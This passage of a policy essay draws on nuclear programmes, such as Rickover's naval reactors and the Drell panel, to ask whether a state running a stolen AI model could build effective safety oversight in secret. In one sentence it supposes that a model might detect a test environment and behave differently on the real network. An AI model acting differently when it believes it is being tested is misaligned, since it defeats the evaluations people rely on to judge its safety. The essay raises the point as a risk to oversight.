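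Workers at the weapons plants also had a stake in safety, because they were exposed to the hazards. In 2000 Congress set up a compensation scheme for those who had become ill. It excluded employees who had worked only on naval reactors. Mueller and colleagues attribute this exclusion to how well the naval programme had protected its workers. The naval laboratories and the weapons plants belonged to the same department and kept similar secrets, so secrecy cannot explain the difference in their safety records.

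### What the safer programmes had

| Condition | Naval reactors | Nuclear weapons | Weapons plants before 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate authority over safety | A director with power over design and operation | Sandia could advise, but the armed forces resisted refits | None |
| Staff who bear the risk | Crews | Aircrews and handlers | Plant workers |
| Stable technology | One basic reactor type since the late 1950s | Designs that served for decades | Reactors that ran for decades |
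| Time to learn it | Years of training for each operator | Decades of study | Decades of operation |
| Cleared outsiders | Regular design reviews, by invitation | Drell panel in 1990 | Few before 1987 |

The weapons plants had staff at risk, a stable technology and plenty of time, but their safety record was poor. They lacked a strong safety authority and regular outside review. Three programmes are too few to prove that this explains the difference, and the plants were also older and handled messier materials. Still, the comparison suggests that a personal stake does little good unless somebody has the expertise and power to act on it.

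### What a thief could copy

A state running a stolen AI model could set up a separate safety authority in secret. It could appoint its director for eight years, give that person direct access to the head of government and let any technician stop the model. It could also require staff to report every small fault. This would be easier with an AI model than with a reactor, because a computer can record everything the model does.

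A state that had stolen a model would have more trouble finding a suitable director. Rickover's engineers had designed the reactors and knew why each part was there. The director of a stolen model would have to judge a system that nobody in the country had built. Staff who had trained the state's own models would know a lot about AI, but not about the stolen model's particular faults. They would also have no instrument like the radiation meters that showed the Navy when a worker had been exposed, even if nobody had noticed a mistake.

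Operators can learn to run a complex machine they did not design. Britain's first nuclear submarine, Dreadnought, had an American reactor, which Britain bought from the United States under a 1958 agreement. The agreement also covered information about the reactor's safety features and operation. A state that stole a model could not ask its maker for this kind of help without admitting the theft.

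The thief would have trouble making its staff bear the risk. It could run the model on the networks that hold its officials' pay and medical records, so that some accidents would harm them. The officials would then have good reason to stop the model from damaging those networks, but no more reason than before to worry about it harming a hospital abroad.

A secret AI operator could more easily match the Navy's stable technology. The Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid metal in the submarine Seawolf, then chose water-cooled reactors for all its later nuclear ships, and engineers have improved that basic type ever since. Stolen weights do not change unless someone retrains them, so a state could keep one model for years and get to know it well, but its rivals would be using better models by then. In 1991 a supervisor at one of the Navy's training reactors needed at least five years of training,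 which is longer than most AI models stay competitive.

Work done quickly can still be careful. Rickover got the nuclear submarine Nautilus to sea in less than seven years, during an arms race, partly by building a full-size reactor on land and running it before the submarine sailed. A thief could likewise run its model on a copy of a real network first, though a model that detected the test might behave differently on the real one.

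### Outsiders who can keep a secret

A secret operator could also bring in outsiders with security clearances. The Drell panel had only three members, so a similar panel would add little to the risk of a leak. The state could choose scientists from universities or rival ministries and let them pick their own tests. It could pay them from a budget that the operator does not control, as in the Gujarat trial of pollution auditors.

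Critics of the self-interest argument object that such a panel is a form of external scrutiny. If naval reactors and nuclear weapons became safer partly because cleared outsiders examined them, their safety records cannot show that an operator's own stake is enough. This objection seems right, because the Drell panel answered to Congress, and the armed forces could neither command its members nor stop them from publishing their conclusions.

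Defenders can reply that the panel still shows that secrecy and scrutiny can coexist, since its members read classified files and published their main conclusions without revealing how to build a bomb. A state might therefore hide a stolen model and still have it examined well. But this reply gives up the original claim that the state's own stake in avoiding accidents makes scrutiny unnecessary, because it relies on the state to invite scrutiny.

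A panel inside a secret AI programme would also be weaker than Drell's. It could not publish anything, since even an unclassified summary would reveal that the model existed. If the head of government had personally ordered the theft, the panel might have nobody above the operator to appeal to. Its members would then be internal reviewers, with influence only as long as the leader wanted to hear from them.

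Such a panel could still help the state a good deal, but like any internal reviewer, it would protect foreigners only if the state told it to. Drell's panel had an easier task because Congress asked it to make American weapons safer for Americans.
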